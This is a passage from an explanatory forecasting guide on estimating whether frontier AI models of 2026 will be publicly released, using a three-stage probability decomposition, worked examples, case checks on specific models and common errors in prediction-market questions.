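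The record of 2026 supports numbers of roughly this size. After $s$ successes in $n$ cases, a standard rough estimate of the chance of another success is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. Anthropic and OpenAI launched six flagship models to the public between June and November: Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The government did not keep any of them from the public for close to six months, so the estimate for the last stage is $7/8$, or about 0.88. OpenAI also wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra but cancelled it after poor test results. If that counts as a failure at the second stage, the estimate there is $7/9$, or about 0.78. Anthropic did not plan to sell two other models, Mythos Preview and Model 2, so the estimate for the first stage is $8/11$, or about 0.73.

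The estimate for the first stage is probably too high. Labs rarely announce models they never meant to sell, so the count leaves out an unknown number of them. Also, several of the six launches were updates to earlier models, so the six together are weaker evidence than six independent decisions.

The biggest obstacle in this example is that the lab may not want a release. If the lab were certain to want one, the total would rise from 0.48 to 0.68. Removing the government's power to block a release would raise the total only to 0.56.

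A forecast for Anthropic's next model should start lower because of the November pause. If the pause reduces the first number to 0.5 and the others stay the same, the result is 0.34. The forecaster could count the pause as evidence about the lab's wishes or about its rules, but should lower only one of those two numbers for it.

The formula also assumes that nobody forces a lab to release a model, which was true in 2026. If Patel's proposed rule became law, some labs would reluctantly release models so that they could use them for research, and the forecaster would have to add the chance of this happening separately.

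### Why the probabilities must be conditional

The same facts affect all three stages. A model that is very good at hacking makes its developer more hesitant, is harder to clear under the lab's rules, and is more likely to alarm officials. Multiplying three separate estimates as if they were independent therefore gives the wrong answer.

Suppose half of all new models are ordinary and half are alarming, and that within each group the three stages are independent.

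| | Ordinary model | Alarming model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab wants to release it | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| The rules would allow it | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| The government would not block it | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Multiplying the first three averages gives 0.38, but the true chance is 0.48. The true chance is higher because the lab and its rules have already held back many of the alarming models, so most of those that reach the government are ordinary. Officials would object to a quarter of all models but to only about one in seven of those that reach them, so the worked forecast uses 0.85 for the last stage rather than 0.75.

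Forecasters can also easily count the same obstacle twice. A lab that expects officials to object may decide not to release a model at all. A forecaster who lowers the probability that the lab will want to release a model for this reason should then estimate how officials would treat only the models the lab still wants to release, which will be less controversial.

The average chance of release stops being useful once the forecaster knows whether the model is ordinary or alarming. In this example, an ordinary model has an 81% chance of release and an alarming one has 14%. A credible report about a model's hacking ability or its behaviour in internal tests can therefore change a forecast more than refining the average can.

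### A fully automated researcher

Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All three numbers should be lower for such a model.

The lab would have far more reason to keep the model to itself. In the earlier example of how a lab divides its computing power, even a lab short of cash stopped releasing its best model once research became about twice as productive. A superhuman researcher would probably raise productivity by more than that. Competition would push the lab toward release, since a rival a few months behind might release a similar model first. A probability of 0.35 that the lab wants to release the model seems reasonable.

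Its rules would also be a bigger hurdle. Anthropic's binding commitments might still permit a release, but OpenAI's Critical level would require adequate safeguards before development could even continue, and Google would need a safety case. Officials would have a new worry as well, because the model could help Chinese labs catch up. With 0.6 for the rules and 0.7 for the government, the chance of release within six months is

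$$0.35\times 0.6\times 0.7 \approx 0.15.$$

These probabilities are guesses based on almost no historical record. Someone who thinks competition will keep labs selling their models could multiply 0.6, 0.8 and 0.85 to get 0.41. Someone who expects labs and governments to become much more cautious could multiply 0.15, 0.4 and 0.5 to get 0.03. Both would still give the model a lower chance of release than an ordinary frontier model of 2026.

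The 15% also includes a release like Fable 5's, with frontier AI research blocked. If a released model has a 30% chance of coming without such a block, the public has only about a 4% chance of getting a model it can use as an automated researcher.

A lab that intends to sell its automated researcher may have a far stronger model in-house before the release is ready. In *AI 2027*, only four months separate the superhuman AI researcher from superintelligence, and *Model access for third-parties* predicted that public models would lag internal ones by three to six months. Once the lab no longer needs the older model for research, it might be more willing to sell it.

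### Checking the method on three models

We can't tell whether 0.48 was a good estimate, because there are only three cases and their outcomes were already known. But we can use the cases to check whether the three stages cover what happened.

| Model | Did the lab want a public release? | Did its rules allow it? | What did the government do? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Not of this model | Never came to a decision on general sale | Objected to more partners | Limited release only |
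| Fable 5 | Yes | Yes, with safeguards | Tested it, then forced its withdrawal three days after launch | Public, with a 19-day interruption |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes | Yes | Asked for a limited launch first | Public 13 days later |

The method correctly gives Mythos Preview a low chance at the first stage. But a forecaster who stopped there would have expected the public to wait much longer than two months for a model of similar ability. Anthropic had tied wider access to better safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and was already working on them. The forecaster should also have estimated how soon Anthropic could finish that work.

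It also makes a large difference whether the question is about one model or any model as good. If three labs each had a comparable model and each had an independent 0.48 chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one would do so is

$$1-(1-0.48)^3 \approx 0.86.$$

The Manifold forecasters gave almost the same figure in April for a release before November, though the match is partly luck. Labs are not independent, since one government order or serious accident could stop all of them, which lowers the true figure. But the calculation shows how the public can be likely to get a model of this kind even when each lab is undecided about releasing its own.

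Fable 5 passed all three stages and was then recalled. The method correctly predicts its release but not its recall, because it assumes the government decides only once, before launch. A forecast of whether people can use a model on a certain date needs another factor for the chance that the lab or the government has withdrawn it.

A stage can't always have a yes or no answer. For GPT-5.6, the White House requested a limited launch, which delayed the full release but didn't block it. A forecaster with a deadline of 30 June should have expected that request to decide the outcome, while one with a deadline at the end of July could almost have ignored it.

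### Common errors

Traders on another Manifold question had to ask whether Project Glasswing meant that Anthropic had "released" Mythos, and the question's writer ruled in April that it did not. From the start, Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by* counted an open beta or a waiting list that anyone could join as public, but not a closed beta or private access. Metaculus' *What will be the access status of Claude Fable and Mythos* listed the two models separately and included an option for access in the United States only. The June export order made that outcome a real possibility, though a question writer could easily leave it out.

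A forecast can also turn out wrong because a model is released under a different name. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the public was getting a Mythos-tier model. On the prediction market Kalshi, the price of a bet that Mythos would be released before August fell sharply on the same news, according to Octagon AI. Traders took the launch under another name to mean that Mythos itself would stay restricted. Someone who correctly predicted that the public would get this level of ability could therefore have lost money by betting on Mythos. Polymarket, by contrast, described Fable 5 as "also known as" Claude Mythos in a later market on the model's return.

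The opposite mistake is to count the release of a smaller model as the release of the full one. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain announces that it has built AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, while its researchers keep the stronger Agent-3. A casual reader could easily conclude that the public now has Agent-3. Requiring the released model to have the same weights as the model being forecast prevents this error.

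Benchmark scores can also be misleading, because safeguards can change which model answers. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators had to decide whether to count tasks that Fable 5 had handed off to the weaker Opus 4.8. Some evaluators measured Fable 5 alone, and others included refusals and the weaker model's answers, as customers would see them. The second approach is better for judging what the public has received.

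Even an official announcement may not settle a forecasting question. After OpenAI announced that it had built its automated research intern, FutureSearch gave only a 43% chance that the system met the strict definition in its question, mainly because of the word "autonomous". Forecasters would have the same dispute over whether the public will get "an automated researcher" before they considered access.

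Forecasters who ask only whether a lab will release a model also miss the most useful information, which is when it will. In June, traders in Polymarket's *Next Mythos-Class Model released by* market put the chance that Anthropic would release another such model at 45% by the end of July, 63% by the end of August and 81% by the end of September. They had bet less than $500 in total, so the prices reflect very few people's views. Fable 5.1 came out in September. The traders were right that a release by the end of September was likely, but they had put most of the probability on earlier months.

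Converting a chance of release from one deadline to another also requires an assumption about timing. If a model has a 48% chance of release within six months and the monthly chance never changes, it has a 20% chance within two months and a 73% chance within a year. In reality, the monthly chance is low while the lab builds safeguards, rises around the planned launch and falls again once a better model replaces the old one. A model that has stayed internal for a year is less likely to be released than the 73% suggests, because by then the lab may have no reason to release it.
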